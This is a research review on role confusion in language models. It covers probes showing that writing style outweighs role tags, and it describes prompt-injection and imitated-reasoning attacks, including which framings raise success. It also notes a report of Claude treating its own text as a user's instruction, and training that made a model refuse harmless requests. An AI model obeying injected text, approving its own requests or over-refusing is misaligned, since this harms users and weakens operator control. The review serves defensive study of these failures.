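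A classifier that saw only the text could do no better than chance, since the five copies have identical words. Position could still have revealed the role, because some models put their reasoning inside the assistant's turn, before the final reply, so the researchers added filler text to even out the positions. They also accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web passages and could identify the roles in real, correctly tagged conversations.

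### One conversation with three sets of tags

The first tests used gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and a short conversation in which a user asks how to grow tomatoes. With the correct tags, the model's reasoning averaged 85% CoTness, compared with 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the assistant's replies. The probe's training data contained no conversations, so these scores were a good sign that it worked.

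Ye and colleagues then removed all the tags. The reasoning still had a CoTness of 83%, though a probe that had learned only the effect of tags might have found nothing. In the third test, they put the whole conversation inside user tags. The reasoning still had a CoTness of 85% and a Userness of only 2%, and the assistant's replies still had an Assistantness of 92%.

The third test is much more informative than the second. Without tags, style is the best evidence available, so even a model that always relied on tags when they were present might use style. In the third test, the tags clearly indicated the speaker, but the scores matched the style instead. Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style affect the same internal feature, and that style affects it more strongly.

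gpt-oss-20b may be an unusually clear case. In Ye and colleagues' own summary of the work, they note that every model they tested separated user text from assistant text well, but that fewer had a linearly separable representation of reasoning.

### Two hundred conversations in four models

Next, the researchers took 200 conversations from two public collections, kept the human messages, and had each model write its own replies. They measured those messages in user tags and again in tool tags. The tool-tag version resembles a prompt injection.

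| Model | Userness in user tags | Userness in tool tags | Toolness in user tags | Toolness in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

Userness stayed between 76% and 88% inside tool tags. If the tags decided who the model takes to be speaking, Userness would be close to zero and Toolness close to 100%. The models' own replies were even less affected, with an Assistantness of 85% to 98% inside tool tags. The pattern held throughout the layers, so the models do not seem to start with a guess from style and correct it later.

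But in all four models, tool tags did lower Userness and raise Toolness, and text without tags often scored in between. Ye and colleagues describe the tags as weak offsets to the effect of style. Near 100%, a fairly large change in odds can look small as a percentage. For a single token, a fall in Userness from 99.7% to 87.6% would cut the odds in favour of "user" from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The figures in the table are averages over many tokens, so this is only a rough guide to gpt-oss-20b. In gpt-oss-120b, the change is small in both percentages and odds.

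### Position and system messages

System messages vary in style, but they nearly always come first. Ye and colleagues tested whether gpt-oss-20b uses position to recognise these messages. They removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly tagged system message at token 100.

The earliest tokens had a Systemness close to 100%, although they were untagged fragments of conversation. The score then fell almost steadily with position. The real system message scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When the system message came first, as it normally does, Systemness still fell quickly with position.

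This could explain why models give less weight to system messages as they get longer, and why swapping the contents of the system and user messages often leaves the answer unchanged. In both cases, the model may represent the early text as the system message regardless of its tags. In 160 prompts where the system and user instructions conflicted, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for the number of tokens.

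The evidence on position comes from one model. Ye and colleagues expect other models to differ because developers train them on system messages in very different ways.

### From role scores to behaviour

To test whether mistaken role scores are connected to what a model does, Ye and colleagues set up gpt-oss-20b as an agent and asked it to summarise a web page containing an injected command to send a private file to an outside address. The command was always the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions, some of which attributed the command to a particular role. The researchers measured the Userness of the command's tokens before the model wrote any response.

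Over 1,000 trials, the injection succeeded 2% of the time in the group with the lowest Userness and 70% of the time in the group with the highest. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. It could be that such versions simply make better attacks, and that Userness adds nothing. The researchers therefore fitted a regression that also included the stated role:

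$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,U + 0.84\,[\text{user}] - 0.64\,[\text{tool}].$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $U$ is Userness from 0 to 1, and each bracket equals 1 if the surrounding text attributes the command to that role. With the stated role held fixed, a rise of 10 percentage points in Userness is associated with about 80% higher odds of success. So Userness contains information about success that the stated role does not.

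The researchers found a similar link for text that imitates a model's own reasoning. They compared such text with plainer versions of the same argument in 626 attempts to get gpt-oss-20b to answer harmful requests. Average CoTness was 79% for the imitations, 68% for the model's real reasoning and 29% for the plainer versions. The attempts succeeded 9% of the time in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% of the time in the group with the highest.

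Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, rebuilt the probes for two newer models to compare them with other internal signals. Systemness distinguished successful injections from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.82 and 0.80 in the two models, and unsuccessful injections from harmless text with AUROCs of 0.63 and 0.76. These results are consistent with systemness tracking whether an injection will work, not just whether one is present.

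Role confusion can also occur without an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention reports that Claude, in its own turn, wrote text that sounded like a user's command and later treated it as a real instruction. An agent that needs a person's permission before it acts could, in effect, approve its own request this way.

### Does role confusion cause the failures?

Mogford, who professionally tests AI systems for weaknesses, repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b using one consumer graphics card. The effects were in the same direction but differed in size. Mogford accepts that style changes both the role scores and the behaviour, but questions whether one causes the other. If style affects them separately, the probe could predict success without measuring anything the model acts on.

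Mogford tested this by steering the model along the probe's direction for reasoning while leaving the text unchanged. CoTness changed a lot, but success barely changed. This is little evidence against Ye and colleagues, because steering along a direction built from the difference between successful and refused attempts also had little effect. The steering was apparently too weak to change the model's decision.

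When Mogford used activation patching to replace the activations of the imitation with those of its plainer version, success fell from 75% to 25%. But a random change of the same size reduced success just as much. With only 16 requests, the experiment could not have detected a small difference between the two effects.

Two other findings made Mogford lean towards thinking that role confusion is a side effect. About 95% of the difference in activations between the imitations and the plainer versions lay outside the probe's role directions. This is weak evidence, because rewording a passage changes many things that a model represents, most of them unrelated to role. CoTness also stopped predicting success among texts of the same style, which is stronger evidence.

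Charles Ye, who posts as charlescye, replied that the probe's directions measure an internal role feature but do not cause it. Early steering experiments for the paper had looked promising but did not prove robust. To explain why prediction was lost within one style, Ye said that CoTness has to vary a lot for the link to show. He conceded that the experiment with imitated reasoning was the messier of the two, since rewording changes many things at once.

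Ye bases the causal claim instead on the experiment with 212 versions, where the command stayed the same and Userness rose and fell with success. Success can't have caused Userness, because the researchers measured Userness first. A third factor could have caused both, but it would have to change when the real tags change, change when the surrounding text names a different role, and affect whether the model complies. Ye argues that anything that does all three is either the perceived role or part of it.

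The argument works only if the surrounding text affects compliance through the perceived role alone, which is doubtful. Some versions may also make the command stand out more from the page, or look less like an example the page is discussing. Controlling for the stated role removes some of these differences, but not differences in layout.

A later steering experiment on gpt-oss-20b gives more direct evidence. It compared the model's activations on a command when the surrounding text attributed the command to the user with those when the text attributed it to a tool. Adding the difference (user minus tool) raised the success rate of injections from near zero to almost 80%, far above the rate with random directions. Subtracting it from commands attributed to the user reduced their success rate to almost zero. The difference may reflect more than role, such as whether the text is an instruction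 at all, but these results make it much less likely that the representation is a side effect with no influence on the model's behavior.

### Is the tag lost or outweighed?

Ye and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space", meaning in the model's activations. Their results don't establish this. The probes learned to recognise tags from neutral web text, which was possible only because tags have a detectable effect on the activations of the text inside them. The experiments show that style affects the probes' scores more than tags do, but the model could still keep an intact record of the tags elsewhere in its activations.

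Suppose a model represents roles with two numbers. User tags add 1 to both numbers, and tool tags subtract 1 from both. Writing in the style of a user adds 5 to the first number and doesn't change the second. In neutral text, only the tags affect the numbers, so a probe trained on such text learns to add the two numbers and predict "user" if the total is positive. For user-style text in tool tags, the numbers are 4 and −1, which total 3, so the probe predicts "user" even though the second number still correctly indicates a tool tag.

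Information can be nearly absent from one subspace and plentiful elsewhere in real models too. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested for information about who did what to whom in a sentence, which is a different kind of role from the ones role tags mark. In three models, a probe on one subspace was right 57% to 59% of the time (chance was 50%), while a probe on the rest of the residual stream was right 95% to 98% of the time.

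The role probe also divides a total probability of 100% among a fixed list of roles, which doesn't include "a web page that quotes a user". If a model represented an injected sentence that way, the probe could still give it a high Userness, because "user" might be the closest match on the list.

Models' behaviour suggests that role tags have some influence. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) varied position, role and label separately in prompts with conflicting instructions. Among replies that followed one of the two instructions, Qwen3-14B obeyed the higher-ranking role 70% of the time, and 77% when it reasoned first. Qwen3-0.6B was close to chance, at 51% and 53%.

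A probe trained on text whose style and role tags conflict could settle whether a model's activations keep a record of the tags. Researchers would take text in the style of each role, put every text in every role's tags, and train the probe to identify the tags. Since style would not help, the probe would have to find whatever part of the activations depends on the tags alone. They would then test it on new texts in styles it had not seen. If it failed at every layer, Ye and colleagues' stronger claim would look plausible. If it succeeded, the model would have a record of the true role that style does not erase, and the failure would be in how the model uses that record. Success seems more likely, because tool tags shifted the scores in all four models.

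Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, used a design of this kind to test a related distinction, whether a sentence was an instruction to carry out or material to summarise. They wrote 1,440 prompts, with or without quotation marks around the sentence. In the strictest test, the link between quotation marks and the right answer was reversed after the probes were trained. The probes still had an AUROC of 0.924 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.918 in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.508 for a classifier given only features such as length, position and punctuation.

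These results show that a model can represent what a sentence is for in a way that doesn't depend on its format. They don't show whether role tags determine who the model takes to be speaking, because the whole prompt was always a single user message. The words before the sentence, such as "execute" or "summarize", also indicated what it was for, and the comparison classifier had no access to words. Yu and colleagues did hold out one set of phrasings at a time, with AUROCs of 0.951 and 0.943, but related words could still have helped.

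### Style and structure in newer models

Even if a record of the tag survives, models may not use it when asked about the source. Edelman and colleagues tested this by giving models a conversation and asking whether the message containing a certain snippet was a tool result. In one version, a single message contained text from several real messages, so the snippet read as if it came from another role. In the other, the messages were random web text with no role-like style, and the only misleading cue was ordinary text that resembled a boundary between messages.

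Different cues misled different models. Misleading content rarely caused errors in Gemini 3.6 Flash, but misleading structure often did, while GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading content. Style is therefore only part of the explanation, and may be a minor part in some current models. The researchers caution that a model might also rely on different cues in different settings.

They also measured how much such mistakes affect behaviour. In simulated office tasks, they compared how often a model carried out an instruction from the user with how often it carried out the same instruction from a tool result made to look like a user's message. The second rate was 63% of the first for Claude Opus 4.8, 96% for GPT-5.4 and 104% for Claude Opus 5. The comparison accounts for instructions that a model would refuse from anyone. Some real tools filter outside text, which the tests did not, so the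 risk in practice may be lower.

These models are probably much larger than the four that Ye and colleagues probed, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. This may be because ordinary training never penalises a model for inferring the role from content or apparent structure instead of genuine tags. In normal conversations all three agree, so a model that uses any of them will get the role right.

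Edelman and colleagues demonstrated this with a small two-layer transformer trained on artificial conversations. After training on ordinary conversations, it identified roles almost perfectly but failed when the content was misleading, and it attended mostly to nearby content. They then trained it on examples with misleading content. It learned to handle these but began to fail on misleading structure. It now attended to the nearest role name, whether that name marked a real boundary or an imitation.

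Qwen3.5-27B, which at first failed on both misleading structure and misleading content, showed the same lack of transfer. Training on misleading structure fixed the failures on structure but did not improve performance on misleading content. Training on misleading content raised accuracy on some kinds of misleading structure to only 36%.

The researchers also trained new role probes on whole conversations made of random tokens. These probes separated ordinary tool results from successful imitations of users almost perfectly, and better than probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues. This is good evidence for the basic idea of role confusion, because it shows that a successful imitation changes the internal signs of role. It doesn't settle whether the model still represents the tag, because random tokens have no style and so the probes never had to learn to ignore style.

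### Perceiving roles or memorising attacks

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist a prompt injection. With role perception, the model registers that a command came from a web page and ignores it, however it is worded. With attack memorisation, the model matches the command to similar ones it learned to refuse. Only role perception should work against attacks that are new to the model.

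They conclude that current models mostly memorise. Their main behavioural evidence is that models with near-perfect scores on standard tests still fail almost every time against skilled people who keep adapting their attacks. If a model went by the true role, rewording the attack shouldn't help. Their probe results suggest why role perception fails.

Ye and colleagues suggest that models in earlier studies may also have perceived the role correctly and obeyed anyway. Edelman and colleagues' results count against this in the cases they examined. They asked models who had sent each part of a tool result, and found that mistaking the source of an injected passage went together with obeying it. The models named the wrong source only if the injection also worked on them.

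The two-layer transformer doesn't fit either of Ye and colleagues' categories. Further training changed how it identified roles, so it did more than memorise attacks, but outside text could exploit the new method too. A model can therefore get better at identifying roles in one respect without becoming reliable. Some researchers try to avoid this problem by building models that mark the role on every token.

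Ye and colleagues also argue that memorisation has drawbacks even when it works. A model that can't tell its own reasoning from an imitation can resist the imitation only by discounting both. It may then stop acting on conclusions it actually reached, and people who read its reasoning to predict its behaviour would learn less from it. The researchers say the newest commercial models mostly resist imitated reasoning, apparently by discounting text that doesn't resemble their own. Charles Ye also has the anecdotal impression that models that are good at detecting prefills are better at resisting injections. Nobody has published role-probe results for the newest commercial models, whose weights are not public, so it is uncertain whether they have learned to discount unfamiliar text or to distinguish roles more accurately.

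## Conflicts between system and user instructions

A cooking assistant's system message might limit every answer to fewer than 50 words. If a user then asks for at least 300, the instruction hierarchy requires the short answer. A model that writes 300 words may have failed to represent which instruction came from the system message, as role confusion would suggest, or it may have represented the source and followed the user anyway. The reply looks the same in both cases, so researchers have moved the same instructions between the system and user messages and examined the model's activations.

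### Obedience to the system message and to social cues

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 writing tasks with six pairs of incompatible instructions, such as writing only in French and writing only in English. They put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message with the task, then swapped them. A program checked which instruction each reply obeyed. The six models, all from 2024, obeyed an instruction 75% to 91% of the time when it was the only one given. When two instructions conflicted, the models obeyed only the system's instruction in 10% (Qwen2.5-7B) to 46% (GPT-4o-mini) of replies.

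The models also followed some instructions more often than others, regardless of whether the system or the user gave them. For example, all six followed instructions to use lowercase more often than instructions to use capitals. Each instruction was in the system message half the time, so these differences should roughly cancel out. If placement made no difference, about 50% of the replies that followed exactly one instruction should follow the system's.

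Geng and colleagues also tested social cues. They put both instructions in the user message and attributed each to a different source, pairing a chief executive with an intern, the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, or a majority with a minority. They varied the order and the attribution, so 50% again means the cue had no effect.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
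|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Geng and colleagues conclude that models defer more reliably to familiar social authority than to the system message. Every row of their results supports this comparison, but only GPT-4o-mini deferred strongly to all three social cues. Qwen's preference for the chief executive was barely above 50%, and Claude obeyed the intern more often than the chief executive. Claude's preference for the majority was 86% with the instructions in one order and 38% in the other.

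Besides weak obedience, the first column shows that Qwen and Claude clearly favoured the user's instruction, while placement hardly affected which instruction GPT-4o-mini followed. Qwen and Claude may have been responding to the instruction's position rather than its source, however, because it also came last, next to the task.

Models rarely mentioned the conflict. Llama-3.1-70B did so most often, in 20% of replies, and still followed the user instruction in 38% of those. When GPT-4o mentioned the conflict, it followed the user instruction in under 1% of replies, the system instruction in 48%, and neither in the rest.

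### Competing instructions inside Llama-3.1-8B

*Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) expanded these tests to 120,000 prompts and examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Probes at the last token before the reply predicted whether the model would follow the higher-ranking instruction, the lower-ranking one or neither. Their AUROC rose mostly over about the first ten layers and exceeded 0.89.

That score is less impressive than it looks, because it pools three outcomes that were not equally common. Suppose 80% of replies followed the user, 10% followed the system and 10% followed neither. A classifier that ignored the activations and predicted these percentages for every reply would have a pooled AUROC of 0.85.

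The probes for the three social cues pointed in similar directions, while the probe for system–user conflicts was almost perpendicular to them. Zeng concludes that the model represents the two kinds of conflict in distinct subspaces. But the social prompts all had both instructions in one message, so some of the difference may come from the prompt layout.

To see how the instructions compete, Zeng used attention logit attribution, which estimates how much each input token adds to the logit of the reply's first token. For one attention head, the contribution of input token $t$ is

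$$\text{attention to } t \times (\text{what the head copies from } t) \cdot w_y,$$

where $w_y$ is the direction that raises the logit of the predicted token $y$. Zeng added up the contributions of all heads for the system's instruction ($C_S$) and for the user's ($C_U$), and divided each by the total.

For example, suppose the system prompt says to reply in French, the user asks for English, and the reply begins with "The". If the user's instruction adds 3 to the logit of "The" and the system's subtracts 1, the total is 2. The user's share is 3/2 = 1.5 and the system's is −1/2 = −0.5. Zeng counts opposite signs as a detected conflict, and here the user's instruction wins. If the system's instruction had added 1 instead, the shares would be 0.75 and 0.25, and no conflict would be detected because both are positive.

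The signs were opposite in 25.6% of system–user prompts and 16.4% of majority–minority prompts. By Zeng's figures, the system instruction won 10.9% of these conflicts and the majority instruction won 71.7%. The table's caption calls these figures percentages of all prompts, but they must be percentages of detected conflicts, because the majority can't have won a detected conflict in 71.7% of prompts when only 16.4% had one. The system therefore won a detected conflict in about 2.8% of all system–user prompts, and the majority won one in about 11.8% of all majority–minority prompts.

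This pattern would fit a model that registers the disagreement and follows the user anyway, but it doesn't show that the model represents the two instructions as coming from different sources. The opposite signs show only that the instructions push one word's logit in different directions, and Zeng gives no comparison figures for instructions that agree. The sign of a share also doesn't show whether an instruction raised or lowered the logit. If the system's instruction adds 1 and the user's subtracts 3, the total is −2 and the shares are again −0.5 and 1.5, as if the user's instruction had supported the word.

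Zeng also tried to make the model obey the system by steering it with the average difference between majority–minority prompts and system–user prompts. In the few examples tested, steering had the same effect whether the instruction came from the system or the user. It shortened answers when the instruction was to be brief, and made the model write "like" more often, once 339 times, when the instruction was to use the word more. Zeng interprets this as stronger instruction-following in general. Steering may instead have broken the model's text, since the reply with 339 uses repeated one phrase over and over.

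### The System Authority Delta

A model's low rate of obedience to the system message is hard to interpret without knowing how it would settle the same conflict if one person had given both instructions. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added this comparison in *How Language Models Choose Sides*. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible instructions on matters such as language, format and tone, each with a program to check the reply, and tested eight models on 50 tasks. They ran every pair in both directions and used five phrasings of each side's message, for a total of 114,800 prompts per model.

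In two of the four conditions, the model received a single instruction, from either the system or the user. In the third, the system and the user gave opposing instructions. In the fourth, the user's message contained both opposing instructions. All eight models obeyed single instructions at least 94% of the time, so the instructions were not too difficult.

The System Authority Delta (SAD) compares the last two conditions:

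$$\text{SAD} = P(\text{follows the system's instruction}) - P(\text{follows the first of two user instructions}).$$

Suppose a model follows the system message's instruction in 60% of conflicts. If it also follows the first instruction 60% of the time when both are in the user's message, putting the instruction in the system message makes no difference and the SAD is zero. The SAD is +0.20 if the second figure is 40%, and −0.20 if it is 80%.

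| Model | SAD |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

Moving an instruction to the system message made Gemma-4-31B follow it 45 percentage points more often, but made Llama-3.1-8B follow it 29 points less often. Llama-3.1-8B obeyed the system in only 10% of conflicts across all phrasings, so it would have followed the same instruction about 39% of the time if it had been the first of two instructions in a user's message. This estimate is rough because the SAD uses only the plainest phrasing.

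A negative score like this is evidence that the model distinguishes between the two messages, because otherwise moving the instruction should have had little effect. The system's instruction came first in both conditions, so order alone can't explain the change. This is evidence against the strongest form of Ye and colleagues' claim, that models never detect a swap between system and user text. Even gpt-oss-20b, the model they studied most closely, had a SAD of +0.20.

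Gemma-3-27B's chat software has no system role and puts the operator's text into the user's turn, so no tag identifies the operator. Even so, 34% of the model's replies mentioned the contradiction, the highest share of any model, but its SAD was close to zero. A model can therefore detect a conflict between two instructions without a reliable sign of who gave them.

The score rose with size in the Gemma 4 family, from −0.03 for E2B to +0.19 for E4B and +0.45 for the 31-billion-parameter model. Size can't be the whole explanation, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored almost as low as the small Llama. Balp-Straffon and colleagues suggest that Gemma-4-31B may have had stronger training in the hierarchy.

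The wording of the user and system messages also affected the models differently. When the user's request began "Ignore all previous instructions", both Llamas followed the system message at most 2% of the time, while the three models with clearly positive scores showed no comparable drop. gpt-oss-20b followed the system message 27 percentage points more often when the message stated that it had absolute priority, but this statement had almost no effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

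### Predicting the winner

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token before the reply to predict whether the model would follow the system's instruction or the user's. The best probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.97. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 0.50. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their phrasings and which instruction came from the system reached 0.80, 17 percentage points below the best probe. In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, the best probes scored 0.95 and 0.93, beating the equivalent classifiers by 20 and 16 points.

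The comparison classifier could have been stronger, because it added up a separate score for each feature and so couldn't use combinations of features. If a model prefers lowercase regardless of the source, it follows the system prompt when the lowercase instruction is there and the user when the two instructions are swapped. The classifier can't learn that pattern, so some of the 17 points may come from such preferences.

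Predicting which instruction a model will follow is also different from showing that it represents where each instruction came from. A model could represent every source perfectly but always obey the system message, which would leave no variation in the outcome to train a probe on. A probe can also predict the outcome from other cues, such as the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions". A probe for the source would have to predict which message asked for JSON, a structured data format, regardless of what the model then did.

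In Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes also predicted well which instruction would win from the last token of the system message, before the model had processed the user's instruction. These probes could only have used the system message's content and phrasing. Probes trained on one category of instruction also transferred poorly to others, with an average accuracy of 0.50 for Qwen and 0.56 for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. If the probes were detecting a general marker for "the system wins", they should have transferred better.

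### Steering towards the system

The steering experiment is more informative about sources. It tested Llama-3.1-8B on four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and "Hello" or "Greetings" as the first word. The researchers trained a separate probe for each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probe directions and added the average to the residual stream. Obedience to the system instruction rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

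These figures exclude broken replies, which can pass the checks. With one of the other directions, the raw score was 0.276 even though 98.3% of the replies were repetitive loops. The filter didn't catch every error. In one example, the system instruction was to use the present tense and the steered model used the future, but the program counted the reply as present tense because it checked only for past-tense verbs.

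Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each of the four conflicts in both directions. They report that six of the eight cases ended above 0.65, including both directions for lists and both for greetings. The same vector therefore produced whichever list format the system had asked for, bullets or numbers, which a vector that simply meant "use bullets" couldn't do. The model must still have had information about which instruction was the system's, or at least which came first, even though it normally followed the user. This is the best evidence that Llama-3.1-8B registers the source of an instruction even when it follows the user.

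The system's instruction always came first, so the vector might favour the first instruction rather than the system's. Obedience stayed very low in the other two cases. In one of them, the system asked for JSON and the user for plain text. Obedience reached 0.85 when those requests were reversed, so the vector may have pushed towards plain text rather than towards the system's instruction. The experiment also covered only one model, and all the instructions concerned form, not safety.

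The direction that best separated the outcomes in these four conflicts at the same layer raised obedience only to 0.156, and it caused refusals and repetition. To construct this direction, the researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two outcomes, $\mu_S - \mu_U$, and adjusted it for how much the activations normally vary:

$$v = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_S - \mu_U).$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes that variation. A simplified example shows why $v$ can be good for prediction and bad for steering. Suppose one internal number differs by 2 between the outcomes and has a standard deviation of 2, while another differs by 0.1 and has a standard deviation of 0.1. The two are equally informative, because each differs by one standard deviation. But the formula divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.01 = 10, so adding $v$ mostly changes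 the second number. If the answer depends on the first, a push large enough to change the answer would move the second far outside its usual range.

Averaging the separate probes probably helped because it kept what they had in common. The average reached 0.395, while the individual probes reached only 0.11 to 0.26 at the same steering strength. A single probe trained on all the conflicts together also steered less well, because the conflicts with the largest activation differences dominated it.

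The three methods the researchers used to find directions also produced nearly perpendicular or only weakly similar directions from the same data. This weakens Zeng's argument for distinct subspaces, since two probes can point in different directions while detecting the same information. However, Zeng used a single method throughout, and it found similar directions for the three social cues.

### Training models to follow the hierarchy

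If a model represents the source of an instruction but still follows the user over the system message, a natural remedy is to train it to act on the source. Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced this kind of training at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They argued that models were vulnerable to attack because they often gave text from users and third parties the same priority as system messages.

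They made two kinds of training examples. For compatible instructions, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For conflicting instructions, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction, or to refuse if it couldn't otherwise proceed. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing the web as conflicting.

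GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to attacks improved by up to 63% on the main tests, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training. A system message that only explained the hierarchy was much less effective. The trained model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that resembled attacks, which suggests that it had partly learned to recognise suspicious wording. Wallace and colleagues also proposed changing the architecture, for example by giving each level of the hierarchy its own embedding.

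OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user, for companies that build products on its models. In an example from OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), a developer sets up a maths tutor that must not give away answers. When a user asks for just the answer, the model should offer a hint instead.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) describe in *IH-Challenge* the training set that OpenAI built for such conflicts. They used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to give the kinds of replies that score well. Each task has a simple higher-ranking instruction, such as to answer only "Yes" or "No". Another language model writes a lower-ranking message meant to make the trained model break that instruction, then tests and revises the message within a limited number of attempts. A short program scores the trained model's reply.

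The tasks are easy, so that a failure reflects the conflict rather than the difficulty of the instruction. Some tasks also penalise unnecessary refusals. In one, the higher-ranking message gives a password and states that it is not confidential, so a model that has learned to refuse whenever it sees the word "password" fails.

This training raised GPT-5-Mini's average score on 16 tests of the hierarchy from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people who adapted their attacks to the model rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 in system–user conflicts and from 0.83 to 0.95 in developer–user conflicts, but stayed at 0.86 in system–developer conflicts. The model did slightly worse in ordinary chats, where the share of its answers that beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model fell from 0.71 to 0.66.

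These rates of obedience are far higher than those Geng and colleagues found in 2024 models, although the tests differ. Most published methods still cover few levels of the instruction hierarchy. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, no earlier published method had trained models on more than three or four levels, or tested every pair of levels against each other. The method in that paper uses five levels, which makes ten pairs.

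A model that obeys better has not necessarily learned to use the source. Guo and colleagues' most relevant test inserts a fake system message that gives authority to the attacker. The model resisted this attack better after training, even though the attack was not part of that training. It may have learned to rely more on the genuine tags, or to distrust text containing claims of authority. Applying the SAD before and after training would help distinguish these explanations, because plain formatting instructions contain no suspicious wording.

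## Attention and other internal signals when outside text contains instructions

Instructions can also reach a model in text that has no authority, such as a web page. Researchers have looked for internal signals that an injected instruction is present or about to take effect, mostly to build detectors. These signals are also evidence about source tracking, but a detector can work well even if the model doesn't represent where the instruction came from.

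### Attention shifts towards the injected instruction

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured attention from the last token of the prompt, which has the most direct influence on the start of the answer. When the data contained an injected instruction, some attention heads attended less to the trusted instruction and more to the injected one. This shift, which the researchers call the distraction effect, was stronger for the kinds of attack that succeeded more often.

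To find these heads, they compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences plus a simple injected command. They kept a head only if its average attention to the trusted instruction was higher without the command, and stayed higher after they moved each average four standard deviations towards the other. About 0.3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B passed. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, give the score that the published code computes from the selected heads $H$:

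$$F = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \frac{A_h(I)}{A_h(I) + A_h(D)}.$$

Here $A_h(I)$ is the total attention that head $h$ gives to the trusted instruction, and $A_h(D)$ is the total it gives to the data. A low score indicates an injection. On two collections of short prompts, the method had an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 across five models. On one of the collections, using every head in Llama-3-8B instead of the selected few lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.82.

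The distraction effect shows which text the model attends to, but not what source the model attributes that text to. In the harmless examples, the trusted instruction was the only command, while the attacks contained two. A head that attends to commands regardless of their source would give the trusted instruction most of its attention when it is the only command and perhaps half when there are two, so the score would fall during an attack.

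The effect is also less general than Hung and colleagues thought. Kawasaki and Lee applied the method to AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does tasks such as banking and the injected instructions are inside long, structured tool results. The average AUROC across the same five models was 0.97 on short prompts but 0.57 on AgentDojo. The AgentDojo test had 51 samples, so the exact figure is uncertain. The average was 0.89 on a set of emails, each paired with a copy from which a language model had removed only the injection.

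One reason for the failure is that an injection can shift a head's attention either toward the user's task or away from it. In Qwen2-1.5B, the share of attention on the user's task rose in 41.7% of the heads when an AgentDojo result contained an injection, and the original method ignores such heads. When Kawasaki and Lee trained a linear classifier on all the heads, using AgentDojo examples, its average AUROC was 0.94, so injections do change attention in these long prompts.

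### What role tags carry

Role tags, which mark text as the user's or the assistant's, can change how much a model attends to each speaker's text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) compared attention with and without these tags. With the tags, attention to the user's text fell and attention to the assistant's text rose in every model. But the researchers reported results for one attention head per model, chosen because it attended most to the user's text without the tags, so some of the fall may be due to that choice. *ChatInject* (2025) reports that the last token also attends more to outside text when that text is formatted like a chat turn.

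Attention to the tag tokens themselves is harder to interpret, because a token's vector can hold information gathered from other tokens. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports an example from image generators. Five chat-formatting tokens received 76% of the attention from the image to the text, although they contained none of the words describing the picture. Interventions showed that these tokens stored the meaning of the description. So a head that attends to a formatting token may be retrieving a summary of the content.

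The same could happen with roles. Edelman and colleagues worked out a theoretical two-layer model in which the first layer stores a summary of a message's content at its boundary token and records at each role name what kind of message start comes just before it. The second layer can then read the summary, the role name or both. A model that attends to a message boundary could therefore be following the tags or guessing the role from style.

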